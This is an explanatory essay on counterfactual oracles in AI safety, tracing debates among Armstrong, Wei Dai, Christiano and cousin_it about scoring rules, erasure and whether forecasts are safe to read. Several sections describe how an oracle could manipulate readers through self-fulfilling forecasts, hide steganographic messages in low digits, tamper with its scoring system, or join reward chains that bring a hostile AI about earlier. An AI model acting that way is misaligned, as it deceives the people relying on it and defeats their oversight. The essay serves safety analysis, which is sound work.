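# The dangers of forecasting a world in which an oracle's answer was erased

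## How an oracle comes to forecast a world in which nobody read its answer

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. It doesn't trade, send messages or run machines, so people can use a very capable system while taking all the actions themselves. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a variant called the counterfactual oracle. Occasionally, at random, its answer is stored unread, and the oracle is scored for accuracy only on those occasions. It therefore scores best by forecasting what would happen if nobody read its answer, even though people usually do read it.

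An erasure is the random event that hides an oracle's answer. The erased world is the course of events after an erasure, and the read world is the course of events in which people get the answer and can act on it. A counterfactual oracle forecasts the erased world, and people in the read world use the forecast. Whether they can do so safely is disputed. In the erased world, people without an answer may turn to riskier measures, and a hostile AI may arise and write some of the text the oracle is trying to predict.

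### Why accuracy rewards manipulation

Suppose an ordinary oracle forecasts a company's share price, traders see the forecast, and a week later somebody scores it against the market. If the oracle predicts that the shares will be worthless by then and enough people trust the forecast, the company may quickly go bankrupt, which would give the oracle a perfect score. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, use this case to show that the oracle has both the means and the incentive to change what it predicts.

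A forecast is self-fulfilling if it comes true because people heard it, and self-defeating if it fails for that reason. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 infections that moves governments to impose distancing, which prevents many of those infections. Social scientists argued about both kinds of forecast long before anyone applied the ideas to AI. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate back to Oskar Morgenstern in 1928. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, answered pessimists about public forecasting by proving that if the public's reaction varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast will still be accurate after it is published.

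There may be several forecasts that would be accurate once published. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors read the answer too. Announcing 10% or 90% makes that figure come true, and so does announcing 80%, though only precariously. Since all three are accurate once published, something other than accuracy will settle which one the oracle should report.

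A self-fulfilling answer can be far from what would have happened if the oracle had given no answer. Armstrong, in *Predicting perverse donors*, imagines a donor who has already written a cheque for £1,000,000, asks the recipient to predict the gift, and then pays one pound less than the prediction. Only a prediction of zero comes true, so the recipient gets nothing, whatever the sum on the original cheque. Armstrong grants that real donors don't behave like this and that most forecasts change events only slightly. He is more worried about forecasts that give someone the idea for a new course of action. In his example, the owner of a profitable firm asks a trusted AI for next year's profit and is told it will be zero. The owner concludes that the AI has foreseen a disaster and closes the firm, which reduces the profit to zero.

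An oracle clever enough to model its readers could go much further. Armstrong and O'Rorke deliberately assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, maximises reward, and has at least one possible output that would eventually lead people to release it. The oracle picks that output because being released brings the highest reward available. Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in a forum post on how trained oracles might generalise, describe a danger that exists even if the oracle is never released. An oracle scored on accuracy benefits from anything that makes the world easier to predict, and the most predictable worlds may be those in which all humans are dead or controlled by a malign superintelligence.

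### Why a better scoring rule is not enough

Forecasters already have a standard tool for encouraging honesty, the proper scoring rule. It is a formula $S(F, o)$ that gives a score to a reported number $o$ once the true value $F$ has come in, and its expected value is highest when the forecaster reports $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$, the average value that they expect $F$ to take. Armstrong and O'Rorke use a whole family of such rules. For any strictly convex, differentiable function $g$,

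$$S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

This works because the expectation of the right-hand side over $F$ is the height, at $\mathbb{E}(F)$, of the line tangent to $g$ at $o$. Since $g$ is strictly convex, it lies above each of its tangent lines except where they touch. The expected score is therefore at most $g(\mathbb{E}(F))$, and equals it only when $o = \mathbb{E}(F)$. With $g(o) = o^2$, the rule is the squared-error penalty $-(F-o)^2$ plus an $F^2$ term that makes no difference as long as the forecaster can't influence $F$.

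Proper scoring rules assume that the forecaster cannot influence the predicted event, but an ordinary oracle can. Boeken and colleagues find this assumption stated outright in a 1956 paper on scoring by John McCarthy. They prove that classical proper scoring rules generally fail to draw out correct forecasts once those forecasts have influence. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) likewise finds that proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world through their predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) considers strictly proper rules, under which any dishonest report scores worse than an honest one when forecasts have no influence. It shows that for every such rule there are situations with exactly one honest answer and a dishonest answer that scores higher.

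Their bank-run example makes the failure easy to calculate. A newspaper's AI publishes a probability $p$ that a bank will suffer a run, readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are the three that come out exactly right. Under the quadratic scoring rule, honest reports of 10% and 90% each have an expected score of 0.82. But a forecast of 100% pushes the true probability to 94.6% and has an expected score of 0.892, higher than any other report (arithmetic from the paper's formula). So an oracle that maximizes its expected score announces that a bank run is certain. This forecast is slightly wrong and makes the run very likely, even though the oracle could have honestly reported 10%.

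### One episode of a counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rorke keep the scoring rule but change when it applies. In their example, the oracle forecasts a company's share price in three months' time. The operators specify this quantity, $F$, precisely and name in advance the source from which an automatic system will read its true value. The oracle produces its answer $o$, and a random draw then decides whether anyone will see it.

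Most of the time the answer is not erased. The operators immediately shut the oracle down with a reward of zero, which ends its episode. They read $o$ only after that, and may use it however they like. Even if the answer makes the share price soar or collapse, the oracle's reward stays at zero.

Occasionally the draw determines that nobody will read $o$. The automatic system then stores it, waits three months, records the actual price $f$, rewards the oracle with $S(f, o)$ and ends the episode. The operators must get through the quarter without the forecast and without putting the same question to a second oracle. Otherwise the first oracle would be forecasting a world in which people had read the second one's answer.

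The oracle now earns nothing by writing an answer designed to persuade the operators to open the box, because its episode has already ended if they read the answer, and it can earn a reward only if they don't. Everitt and colleagues make the same point with two parallel worlds, one in which people see the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second.

The arrangement also suits warnings. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts, since they ask in order to prevent what the oracle predicts. An ordinary oracle would get a lower score for a warning that people heeded, but a counterfactual oracle would not.

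*Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (Wei Dai, 2019) describes an erasure in machine-learning terms as simply the selection of the current episode for training. Dai quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's reason for making the random selection after the oracle answers, which is that if the oracle can't tell which episodes will be used for training, its good behaviour in training has to carry over to the episodes in which people rely on it.

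### The formula and its premise

Write $E$ for the erasure event, and let $I_E$ equal 1 if erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The oracle's reward is

$$R = I_E\,S(F, o).$$

Episodes without erasure contribute nothing, so the expected reward for giving answer $o$ is

$$\mathbb{E}(R \mid o) = P(E)\;\mathbb{E}\big(S(F, o) \mid E, o\big).$$

The oracle has no control over the draw, so $P(E)$ is fixed. A small $P(E)$ lowers the average reward but doesn't change which answer has the highest expected reward. The oracle therefore faces an ordinary scoring problem in which only the erased world counts, and a proper scoring rule should make it report the expected value of $F$ in that world.

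There is one gap to close. The relevant expectation is $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o)$, and if it varied with $o$ the bank run would be back. So the design rests on a premise:

$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E, o) = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E) \quad \text{for every } o.$$

Once erasure has happened, in other words, the outcome doesn't depend on the answer, because the answer reached nobody. With the premise in place the oracle earns most by reporting

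$$o = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E),$$

the expected value of $F$ given that no one ever reads its output.

*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) restates the premise in a stronger form for a system that simply predicts the next observation in a series. Given the history and a signal that erasure has occurred, the probability of each possible observation must not depend on what the system predicted. The stronger form matters for the squared-error penalty because the penalty's expected value depends on the spread of $F$ as well as its average. An oracle that could narrow the spread would lower its expected penalty by doing so, even if the average stayed the same.

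Either version is a claim about physical equipment and the people around it. Armstrong adds the condition that no information leaks out. In a comment under Wei Dai's post, the researcher Alex Turner objected that this assumes a great deal, since the machine that computes the score is part of the physical world and a capable system could look for ways to tamper with it. A reply held that the risk seems much smaller when the answer sits in a memory buffer and a simple program compares it with a number that somebody produced independently. That comparison seems right, but the premise still fails if the oracle can break out of the buffer. Wei Dai also lists inner alignment as a separate worry. Training might produce a system that pursues something other than the score its designers wrote down, whereas the derivation applies to an oracle that does maximise $R$.

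### The experiment with 26 companies

To show how the two worlds differ, Armstrong and O'Rorke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. The network's input identified the company. If the forecast is erased, company number $i$ makes a profit of $26 - i$. If the public sees the forecast, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of $26 - i$ plus 60% of the network's prediction.

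Company 20 makes 6 if the oracle's forecast is erased, so the counterfactual oracle's correct answer is 6. If that forecast is published, the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$. An ordinary oracle looking for a forecast $x$ that stays correct after publication would answer 10.5, the solution to $x = 4.2 + 0.6x$.

The network learned only from erased episodes, and its mean squared error on those fell to zero. Its error on published forecasts could not reach zero, because even a perfectly trained network undershoots every published profit by 30% of the erased figure. If all 26 companies come up equally often, the calculated mean squared error on published forecasts levels off at about 19.

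This demonstrates clearly and convincingly what the formula means, but it is weak evidence about safety. The network had 26 numbers to learn and could not plan, and the independence premise held because the experimenters had written it into the profit formula.

Heitzig recently objected that the error that never vanished makes the forecast less useful. He argues that once someone has read an answer, the assumption that nobody learns it is false, so the forecast describes the wrong world wherever the outcome depends on what the reader believes. He is right about company 20, since an investor who wants to know the actual profit needs 7.8 and has to work out the effect of publication separately. Armstrong and O'Rorke acknowledge that their oracle predicts the case in which its answer is erased. Removing the incentive to manipulate makes the forecast less relevant, and how much less depends on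 how strongly people react to it.

### An honest forecast can still do harm

Armstrong and O'Rorke conclude that their designs are "both safe and useful". Wei Dai replies that this "seems wrong or misleading". They disagree about how much the proof covers. If its premise holds, the proof shows that the oracle gains nothing by influencing its readers. The forecast is then honest, in the sense that it is a best estimate made without trying to steer anyone. But an honest forecast can still do harm, because it may accurately repeat someone else's manipulative message and so persuade readers of it.

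Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) draw a similar boundary in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They aim to train a predictor that has no stake in the effects of its predictions. They call it honest if its outputs are calibrated and non-strategic, though an honest predictor can still be mistaken. Their safety argument does not cover harm from honest mistakes or from people who misuse accurate predictions.

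Conditioning a counterfactual oracle's forecast on $E$ fixes only that this answer stayed hidden. Companies, governments and other AI systems still act as they otherwise would, and any of them may help to determine $F$. One problem on Wei Dai's list is that the oracle may foresee a hostile agent, such as an unaligned AI or an unfriendly government, taking control of its training signal, and may therefore give an answer that serves that agent at its users' expense. The derivation doesn't rule this out, because the independence premise still holds as long as the agent sets $F$ without having seen $o$. The answer with the highest expected score is then the oracle's best estimate of what the agent will choose.

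## The case that such forecasts are safe to read

People who think these forecasts are safe to read argue that the erased world is just our own world with one answer missing. If the question is about human work, an honest answer shows roughly what people would have produced anyway, so reading it should be about as dangerous as reading a colleague's paper. Wei Dai made this case most directly in the summer of 2019, but he soon became one of its critics.

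### Why the erased world resembles ours

Let $H$ stand for everything that has happened up to the moment of the draw, including which AI systems exist by then and what they are trying to do. A random draw doesn't depend on any of it, so

$$P(H \mid E) = P(H).$$

Because a random draw decides when the system erases an answer, erasure carries no information about the past. A hostile AI is exactly as likely to exist when the system erases an answer as when people read one. This would not hold if the operators chose when to erase. If they erased answers only during emergencies, when nobody had time to read them, the oracle would forecast what follows an emergency, and its readers would get a picture of a world in worse trouble than their own.

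After the draw, the two worlds can differ only because people in one of them lack an answer. This has no effect on tomorrow's rainfall, but it can affect next year's research, because researchers carry on without help they would otherwise have had. The difference should be small because answers are rarely hidden. If the draw hides one answer in a hundred, a team that loses a single forecast has probably read most of the earlier ones.

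### Reading next year's research now

*Contest* (Armstrong, 2019) offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful information out of an oracle without increasing risk. Armstrong warned entrants that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us", because it describes a world we don't live in. His own example avoids this problem by having people do the judging. Suppose funders can't tell which of a million AI safety projects deserve money. They commit to picking two teams at random if the oracle's answer is erased, funding both for a year and comparing the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. If the answer isn't erased, they can fund that team based on a judgment they would have reached themselves a year later.

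In his entry in the comments under *Contest*, Wei Dai proposes asking the oracle to predict the best posts over some future period on the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety. For example, a team might ask in January for the twenty posts that will have the most karma (the site's vote score) at the end of the year. The oracle writes twenty posts, and then the draw takes place.

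If the draw hides the stored posts, the researchers work for the year without them. In December an automatic system collects the twenty real posts with the most karma, and a machine-learning model scores the stored posts by how closely they resemble the real ones. If the draw doesn't hide the stored posts, the researchers read in January what the forum would otherwise have published by December. They can then check the arguments, repeat the experiments and start the year where they would otherwise have ended it.

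They could then ask again. The second answer would describe a year's work by people who had already read the first twenty posts, so it would continue from where those stopped. A team that needed a month to absorb each batch could in principle get through twelve years of research in one year. If each question carried a 1% risk of erasure, the team would have about an 11% chance of losing at least one of the twelve answers, and would then have to do that year's work itself. These numbers are illustrative, and they rest on the strong assumption that the oracle can forecast original research well.

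Wei Dai thought his proposal was safe because "it's just showing us posts similar to what we would have written ourselves". Some of those posts would be wrong, and some would be more persuasive than they deserved to be, but researchers already read posts like that every week. He did see that if the model that scores similarity is insecure, the oracle might write text that attacks the model instead of resembling the real posts. The operators might then have to use a simpler measure, such as word overlap, which is safer but probably less useful because it gives credit for matching vocabulary even when the reasoning is nonsense.

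A second entry, titled "Plagiarize the future", generalises the first to any publication, such as a newspaper, journal, magazine or blog. Readers could use the predicted articles to advance any field of research, make money or prepare for disasters. However, Wei Dai noted that the oracle could not foresee a disaster bad enough to disable its scoring.

He also proposed asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it. After an erasure a real committee would meet and decide, so the content again comes from humans. Through its recommendations, the committee could even have the oracle predict the consequences of several actions before choosing one. But in Wei Dai's version, machinery carries out the answer directly. Nobody has the chance to read a bad recommendation and reject it, so the case for *reading* forecasts doesn't cover this proposal.

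In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), Armstrong gave Wei Dai the prize for the best question to ask a counterfactual oracle. He wrote that the best suggestions used the oracle to learn what humans would have achieved by doing some difficult piece of work. The prize is good evidence that Armstrong, who designed counterfactual oracles, found the proposals useful. It is weaker evidence that they are safe, since he also rewarded another entrant for finding a flaw that appears when several oracles forecast overlapping periods.

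### What training selects for

While thinking about his entries, Wei Dai noticed that they looked like a way of building supervised learning on top of a system made for reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and training strengthens whatever brings reward, which can include influencing people. In supervised learning, training adjusts the model to bring each output closer to a correct answer, called a label. In his proposal, the real forum posts are the labels. He wondered why anyone would do this instead of using supervised learning directly.

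That September he developed the idea in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. The independence premise becomes a rule that the people who produce labels may look at the question, and often have to, but may not look at the oracle's answer. The oracle also keeps learning as long as people use it, so that it can adjust as the world changes. He warned that an oracle built with the techniques of the time might perform very badly, possibly malignly, while it adjusted.

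On this account, the system need not contain an adversary. Training rewards output that matches what people actually wrote, and persuading someone doesn't improve the match.

Paul Christiano argued for something similar in Armstrong's contest thread, in a long exchange with Wei Dai about an entry from Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher. In Hubinger's scheme, if the oracle's answer is erased, a person answers the question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the oracle's reward depends on how well its hidden answer matches the person's. Wei Dai asked whether the oracle might slant its answers to the smaller questions to make the person's final answer easier to predict. Christiano replied that an oracle concerned only with its score on the current question has no reason to do that, and that if it cares about its score more broadly, there is a problem with or without Hubinger's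 scheme. They then considered increasingly elaborate ways for oracles to influence one another, until Christiano said that this felt like "a doomed game" and that they should reason from selection instead of incentives.

Wei Dai asked Christiano what he meant. Christiano explained that to argue from incentives is to claim that some property is the best way to get a high reward, and to conclude that a model trying to get a high reward will have it. As an example of the kind of argument he didn't want, he gave the claim that a model won't manipulate because manipulation doesn't help to get a high reward. To argue from selection would instead be to establish that some model in the class has the desired property and that training will find such a model.

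This complaint applies to the proof that a counterfactual oracle reports honestly, because that proof is about which answer earns the most reward. Wei Dai observed that the complaint seemed to count against the whole setup of the contest. Christiano replied that some arguments from incentives are weaker than others, especially where the incentives favor something different from what training would plausibly select.

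The argument from selection bases the safety case on more realistic assumptions. Christiano describes normal practice as gathering data and then searching for the parameters that would have predicted those data best. A set of parameters gets no credit for making the world easier to predict, because the data already exist when the search begins. Wei Dai objected that real training also uses regularisers, techniques that favour some models over others to stop them from merely memorising their data. Christiano thought this amounted to searching a smaller set of models and didn't affect the argument.

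He even doubted that erasure was necessary. Developers could train on every episode, including those in which people read the answer. He accepted that this process would settle on forecasts that stay accurate after publication, but asked why that would be bad. One reason is that in Heitzig's startup example, training on published forecasts could settle on either 10% or 90%. Training only on erased episodes avoids this ambiguity, so erasure still seems worth having.

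However, selection acts only on behaviour during training. In the comments under his September post, Wei Dai compared a model that tries to match the label with one that tries to get a good reading from the scoring equipment. The two behave identically as long as neither has a chance to tamper with the equipment, so training doesn't favour one over the other. He then realised that even the first model might try to change the label if it could break out of its box. The operators need a model that acts as though it had no influence on the label even when it has some, which he called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

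Hubinger raised a related worry that models which care about later episodes might be simpler and so easier for training to find. Against this, Christiano said that most learning algorithms then in use were known to converge, at least roughly, on doing well within each episode. That is reassuring about the pressure training applies, but it doesn't settle the worry about inner alignment. Supervised learning therefore removes the most obvious reason to expect manipulation from the oracle itself, but doesn't rule it out.

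### When another AI writes the posts

Christiano mentioned in passing that developers gather their data in a world with many other machine-learning systems. Some of those systems may write text. Under the forum-post entry, Chris Leong asked Wei Dai: what if another AI would have written some of those posts to manipulate us? Good training doesn't prevent this, because a more accurate oracle copies the manipulative post more faithfully.

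Wei Dai replied that if this seemed a realistic concern for that period, one could ask about a more secure forum, such as a private one inside an AI safety research team.

The easiest attack on a public site would be for an AI to open accounts, publish posts and vote for them. The question asks for the posts with the most karma, so enough false votes would put a post into the forecast. Thirty researchers who know one another could prevent this by confirming that each post came from a colleague and restricting voting to themselves.

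But a login controls only who may post, not where members get their ideas. Somebody in the erased world may read a persuasive paper by a hostile AI, believe it and summarise it for the team. Another member may draft posts with an AI assistant. In both cases the forecast includes the AI's work under a trusted colleague's name, which may make readers less careful than with a stranger's post.

The forum also has to stay secure until the scoring. The oracle predicts whatever will be on the site by then, including anything an intruder puts there, so the team's defences have to withstand the AI systems of that date. An inspection today is decent evidence that they will for a question about next month, but very weak evidence for a question about the next ten years, and the longer period would save researchers the most work. Keeping the forum private also limits how much there is to read, because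 thirty people write much less than a whole field does.

Wei Dai later saw the problem as broader than his reply had allowed. After another participant in the *Contest* thread described how hostile AIs might exploit oracles in general, he wrote that Leong had made a similar point and that he hadn't realized how general it was. He now thought the problem might also affect other systems that predict or imitate people, including Christiano's.

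Even if every AI author were excluded, the oracle could still make errors of its own. In his September post, Wei Dai asked whether an oracle that can't predict humans exactly might predict a human-like agent with non-human values. That agent's posts could read like the team's own while arguing for things nobody on the team would want. Researchers would catch the crude cases, but an error that only shifted which projects looked promising would be much harder to notice.

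### What the case assumes

The case for reading these forecasts assumes that losing the answer changes little. The random draw guarantees this only up to the moment of erasure. After that, the effect depends on how much people were relying on the forecast. A team that treats the twenty posts as a bonus will cope better without them than one that has planned its year around them.

The case also assumes that the predicted authors are human and that no hostile AI has written or steered what they publish. This is most plausible for a small group over a short period.

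Finally, the argument requires that nobody in the erased world reads the stored answer. This is hard to ensure when a file that may contain a year of the team's own discoveries sits on a disk until December. If somebody opens it in June and the team starts developing its ideas, the independence premise fails, and the oracle scores well by writing whatever people are likely to copy.

Much the same text could also get out through another group's oracle. A commenter under Wei Dai's September post pointed out that several groups might run their own oracles, each with its own random draw, so one group's answers could remain in circulation when another's were erased. Wei Dai vaguely agreed and asked for a specific example. One example is two teams that both ask for next year's best forum posts. If each draw has a 1% chance of erasure, the second team still reads its own answer in 99 out of 100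 cases where the first team's is erased. That answer may be nearly identical to the erased one, and the second team can publish its ideas on the forum that the first oracle is predicting.

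## The case that long forecasts should not be read

The user cousin_it on LessWrong, a forum for discussing rationality and AI, thought that running several oracles at once could do much more harm than leaking a team's ideas. In the summer of 2019, he entered Armstrong's contest with a new use for a counterfactual oracle and warned in the same comment that a hostile AI could exploit it. He soon argued that people shouldn't use such oracles at all.

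### A letter to one's past self

In his entry, in the comments under *Contest*, people promise that if the draw hides the oracle's answer, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can, addressed to themselves at the start of that week. They ask the oracle to predict that message. If the draw doesn't hide the answer, they read it at once and learn what they would have wanted to know about the coming week.

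The message could contain lottery numbers, scientific papers or the locations of coming disasters. Wei Dai's forum proposal fixes in advance what kind of text the oracle will predict. In cousin_it's version, people decide what to write after seeing the week's events, so they can report something that nobody had thought to ask about. The only restriction is a limit on length, and he suggested that without it they could send the whole internet. Armstrong and O'Rourke put no limit on how much data a counterfactual oracle can output.

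People could also pass messages back from further ahead. Suppose the draw hides the oracle's answer on 1 January. On 7 January, a day before they have to write their message, people ask a second oracle for the message they would write on 14 January. They read its answer and copy the best parts into their own message. The first oracle predicts that message, including the copied parts, so anyone who reads its forecast on 1 January gets news from two weeks ahead. About sixty oracles spaced like this would cover a year.

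cousin_it called this a bucket brigade and immediately said it was a bad idea. If a hostile AI takes over in December, it can write the last message itself. That message only has to persuade its readers to copy part of it into theirs, and so on back to January, when nobody has built the AI yet. If the people who read it in January follow its instructions, they may build the AI eleven months early.

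### Why he concluded that people shouldn't use these oracles

If a hostile AI takes over during the year covered by a one-year forecast, it can write the text that the oracle is predicting. The forecast then carries that text back to the start of the year in a single step, without a bucket brigade. A longer horizon gives such an AI more time to appear and to write something that ends up in the forecast. Many short forecasts are as exposed as one long one if they form a bucket brigade.

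Bandwidth matters because a long answer, unlike a yes or no, has room for a program, a blueprint or a sustained argument. cousin_it thought that short answers carried a milder version of the danger. His example was another of Wei Dai's entries, in which people always read the answer and the oracle may only pick an action from a list they wrote. The oracle's reward depends on how good the consequences are. If one of the actions would stop a hostile AI that is about to arise, the oracle may do better by recommending a different one, so that the AI wins and gives the oracle the highest possible reward. This could be disastrous, but at least the oracle can't add a plan of its own to the list.

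cousin_it considered a rule under which people would use only short-horizon oracles, and would never ask one while still within the horizon of another. He objected that it would need worldwide coordination and that it protects only the past. Someone who reads a one-week forecast today is relying on everyone in the erased world to keep the rule for the next week. If one group breaks it on Thursday by asking for a ten-year forecast, text from ten years ahead can find its way into the message that today's reader sees. People would always be tempted to break the rule, because long and overlapping horizons give them more power.

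He concluded that using high-bandwidth oracles would probably make a hostile AI both more likely and earlier, and that such oracles "are dangerous and shouldn't be used". He then submitted this conclusion to a contest for good questions. His original entry made a more modest claim, that people should use oracles less as the risk of a hostile AI grows, which seems much easier to defend than a ban. Wei Dai called the conclusion too categorical, since an oracle might still be the best option in some circumstances. cousin_it, whom Armstrong rewarded for finding a flaw with overlapping horizons, agreed with Wei Dai.

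### Hostile text in an honest forecast

A hostile AI in the erased world could harm readers without knowing that the oracle exists. Suppose it writes a persuasive paper promoting a flawed method of testing AI systems, and researchers there believe the paper and include it in the message to their past selves. The oracle predicts the message, so researchers in the read world get the paper before the AI has written it.

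The paper is likely to fool the forecast's readers too, because they are nearly the same people as its intended readers. They may even be easier to fool, since nobody has had time to publish a rebuttal. But much of what an AI writes for its own world, such as orders to a factory that nobody has built yet, would be harmless to read in ours.

An AI that does know about the oracle could deliberately write to influence us. cousin_it's scheme gives it an ideal opportunity, because people have already promised to write to the past. The AI could take over, wait for the appointed day, imitate the team's style and write whatever is most likely to make the readers build it. This message would be more dangerous than the paper because the AI would choose every sentence for its effect on us. But the AI would have to care about what the message does in a world it can't observe, and people disagree about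 whether it would.

The oracle has reason to predict a hostile AI's text only if the scoring system survives the takeover, whether the AI is writing to us or only for its own world. For the same reason, the oracle can't foresee a disaster that disables its scoring. An AI that wanted to reach us would take care to keep the scoring system running, but one writing only for its own world might destroy it without noticing.

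Neither the misleading paper nor the deliberate message interferes with the proof that the oracle is honest. Let $M$ be the text that the oracle has to predict, and let $T$ be the event that a hostile AI writes it or shapes what people write. After an erasure,

$$P(M \mid E) = P(T \mid E)\,P(M \mid E, T) + P(\text{not } T \mid E)\,P(M \mid E, \text{not } T).$$

The oracle's stored answer $o$ doesn't affect any of these probabilities. Nobody read it, so it didn't help to bring the AI about, and the AI writes its text without looking at it. Therefore

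$$P(M \mid E, o) = P(M \mid E),$$

which is the independence premise applied to text. An inspection of an oracle that predicted a hostile message would find nothing wrong, because it would be working exactly as its designers intended.

### An AI that rewards the oracle

Armstrong describes a different danger, in which the AI does look at the stored answer. Suppose the draw hides a forecast of a company's share price, and a hostile AI takes over before the automatic system checks the real price. The AI opens the file and looks for a message that would have led readers to build an AI like it sooner. It moves the share price to match the forecast exactly only if it finds such a message. The AI might also break into the oracle's box and give it the highest possible reward directly.

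An oracle that foresees this can improve its expected score by including such a message in its answer. The message has no effect in the erased world, where no human sees it. But the oracle has to write its answer before the draw, so people in the read world receive the same message and may act on it.

An AI that reads $o$ after the erasure and sets $F$ accordingly breaks the independence premise. Armstrong and O'Rourke also assume that nobody can manipulate the automatic system that checks the answer, and an AI that seizes the reward violates that assumption. One participant in the *Contest* thread noticed that the design seems to depend on no future AI arranging the outcome so that the oracle helps bring that AI about.

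A very small chance of a reward could be enough. Suppose the oracle's honest forecast of a share price is uncertain by £5 (one standard deviation), and its penalty is the squared error. An honest answer then has an expected penalty of 25. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a hostile AI will take over in time and reward a helpful message. If the oracle has to shift its forecast by $\delta$ pounds to fit the message in, its expected penalty becomes

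$$0.99\,(25 + \delta^2) + 0.01 \times 0,$$

which is less than 25 as long as $\delta$ is below about 0.50. The oracle can therefore gain by shifting its forecast by up to fifty pence. If the chance of a reward is only one in a million, a shift of up to half a penny still pays. These figures are illustrative, but they show why Armstrong suggests that the oracle might hide its message in the less significant digits of its forecast.

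A message hidden in the last digits of a share price forecast is unlikely to persuade anyone to build an AI. People seldom care about the eighth decimal place, and somebody would have to decode the digits and then act on them. A long text suits this purpose much better, because the oracle can present the message openly as advice.

The scheme also needs an oracle that works out what a future AI would reward and changes its answer to get that reward. According to Christiano's argument from selection, nothing in ordinary training favours oracles that respond to such rewards if no hostile AI has ever given one. The argument doesn't apply to hostile text in an honest forecast, which requires only that the oracle predict well, and training does favour that. For an oracle trained on past erasures, then, hostile text seems the more serious worry.

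### How the chain works

Armstrong showed how rewards of this kind could form a message chain, which he calls a bucket chain. In his example, each oracle predicts two days ahead, and a hostile AI arrives one day after the last oracle answers.

Suppose people question the last oracle at noon on Wednesday, and the automatic system will score its answer at noon on Friday if the draw hides it. Even if every oracle answers honestly, a hostile AI will arrive at noon on Thursday. It then has a day to take control, find the stored answer and fix the outcome. To earn the reward, the last oracle must give an answer that would make its readers launch a hostile AI before noon on Thursday. In this example, they would do so on Wednesday evening.

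People might also question a second oracle at noon on Tuesday, with a horizon that runs until noon on Thursday and so includes Wednesday evening. Even if the system erases Tuesday's answer, people will very probably read Wednesday's, so Tuesday's oracle has to expect that a hostile AI will be running by Wednesday evening. That AI can reward Tuesday's oracle for an answer that would bring about a hostile AI on Tuesday evening. An oracle that people question on Monday can extend the chain by another day.

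| People question the oracle | Scoring after an erasure | The AI that can reward it arrives | Its answer brings about an AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday noon | Friday noon | Thursday noon | Wednesday evening |
| Tuesday noon | Thursday noon | Wednesday evening | Tuesday evening |
| Monday noon | Wednesday noon | Tuesday evening | Monday evening |

If people questioned an oracle every day for a month, a hostile AI due at the end of the month could arrive near the beginning.

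Armstrong's chain differs slightly from the bucket brigade that cousin_it described, in which people copy text from one message into the next and every oracle can be honest. The chain doesn't need people to copy anything, but each oracle in it departs from its honest answer in return for a reward.

Operators could easily miss the overlap that makes the chain possible. When the draw doesn't hide an answer, the oracle's episode ends immediately, so people can question a new oracle every day and almost never have two waiting for a score. After an erasure, the oracle waits two days for its score while people go on using others. Erasures are rare, but a counterfactual oracle forecasts only the case in which one has happened.

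### What the chain requires

The chain has to start with a hostile AI that would appear even if every oracle answered honestly. That AI must also be willing to spend resources for the sake of a world other than its own. The oracle doesn't need to share this unusual concern for other worlds, because in the erased world its answer leads to a reward by ordinary cause and effect.

The horizons must overlap, but they don't have to be the same length. Each AI needs enough time and power to control an earlier oracle's outcome before that oracle is scored. Each answer must also cause the next AI to appear in time, or at least make that more likely. If Wednesday's answer gives people an idea that leads to a hostile AI next year, that AI comes too late to reward Tuesday's oracle, whose episode ends on Thursday.

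These requirements are very hard to meet with a two-day horizon. On Wednesday afternoon, people would have to read an answer, believe it and launch a hostile AI, which would have to control the relevant outcome by noon on Thursday. With a one-year horizon, people would have months to build the AI, and it would have months to gain control. This is far more plausible, which is a strong reason to worry more about long forecasts than short ones.

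### Can a chain create a hostile AI?

Armstrong claimed that a chain can hasten a hostile AI but can't create one. If no hostile AI would ever appear while the oracles were answering honestly, nobody would reward the last oracle, so it would have no reason to change its answer. He concluded that preventing future hostile AIs would be the best solution, if people could manage it. But if several AIs might arise, some friendly and some hostile, and only the hostile ones were willing to reward oracles, he thought the chain could help a hostile AI arrive before a friendly one.

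Even for a single oracle, his claim is misleading when the hostile AI is only a possibility. In the share-price example, a 1% chance of a reward from a hostile AI was enough to change the oracle's answer. Suppose the new answer has a 50% chance of persuading its readers to build a hostile AI. Their risk over that period rises from 1% to about 50%, and in most cases where they build one, no hostile AI would otherwise have appeared in that time. cousin_it's original conclusion, that oracles would make a hostile AI more likely and make it arrive earlier, therefore seems closer to the truth.

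A commenter raised a more fundamental objection. Two oracles running at the same time, each with its own random draw, might cooperate to bring about an AI that rewards them both, even if no hostile AI was already on its way. If the system erases the first oracle's answer, people will probably still read the second's, which could lead them to build an AI that rewards the first. The first oracle's answer could do the same for the second.

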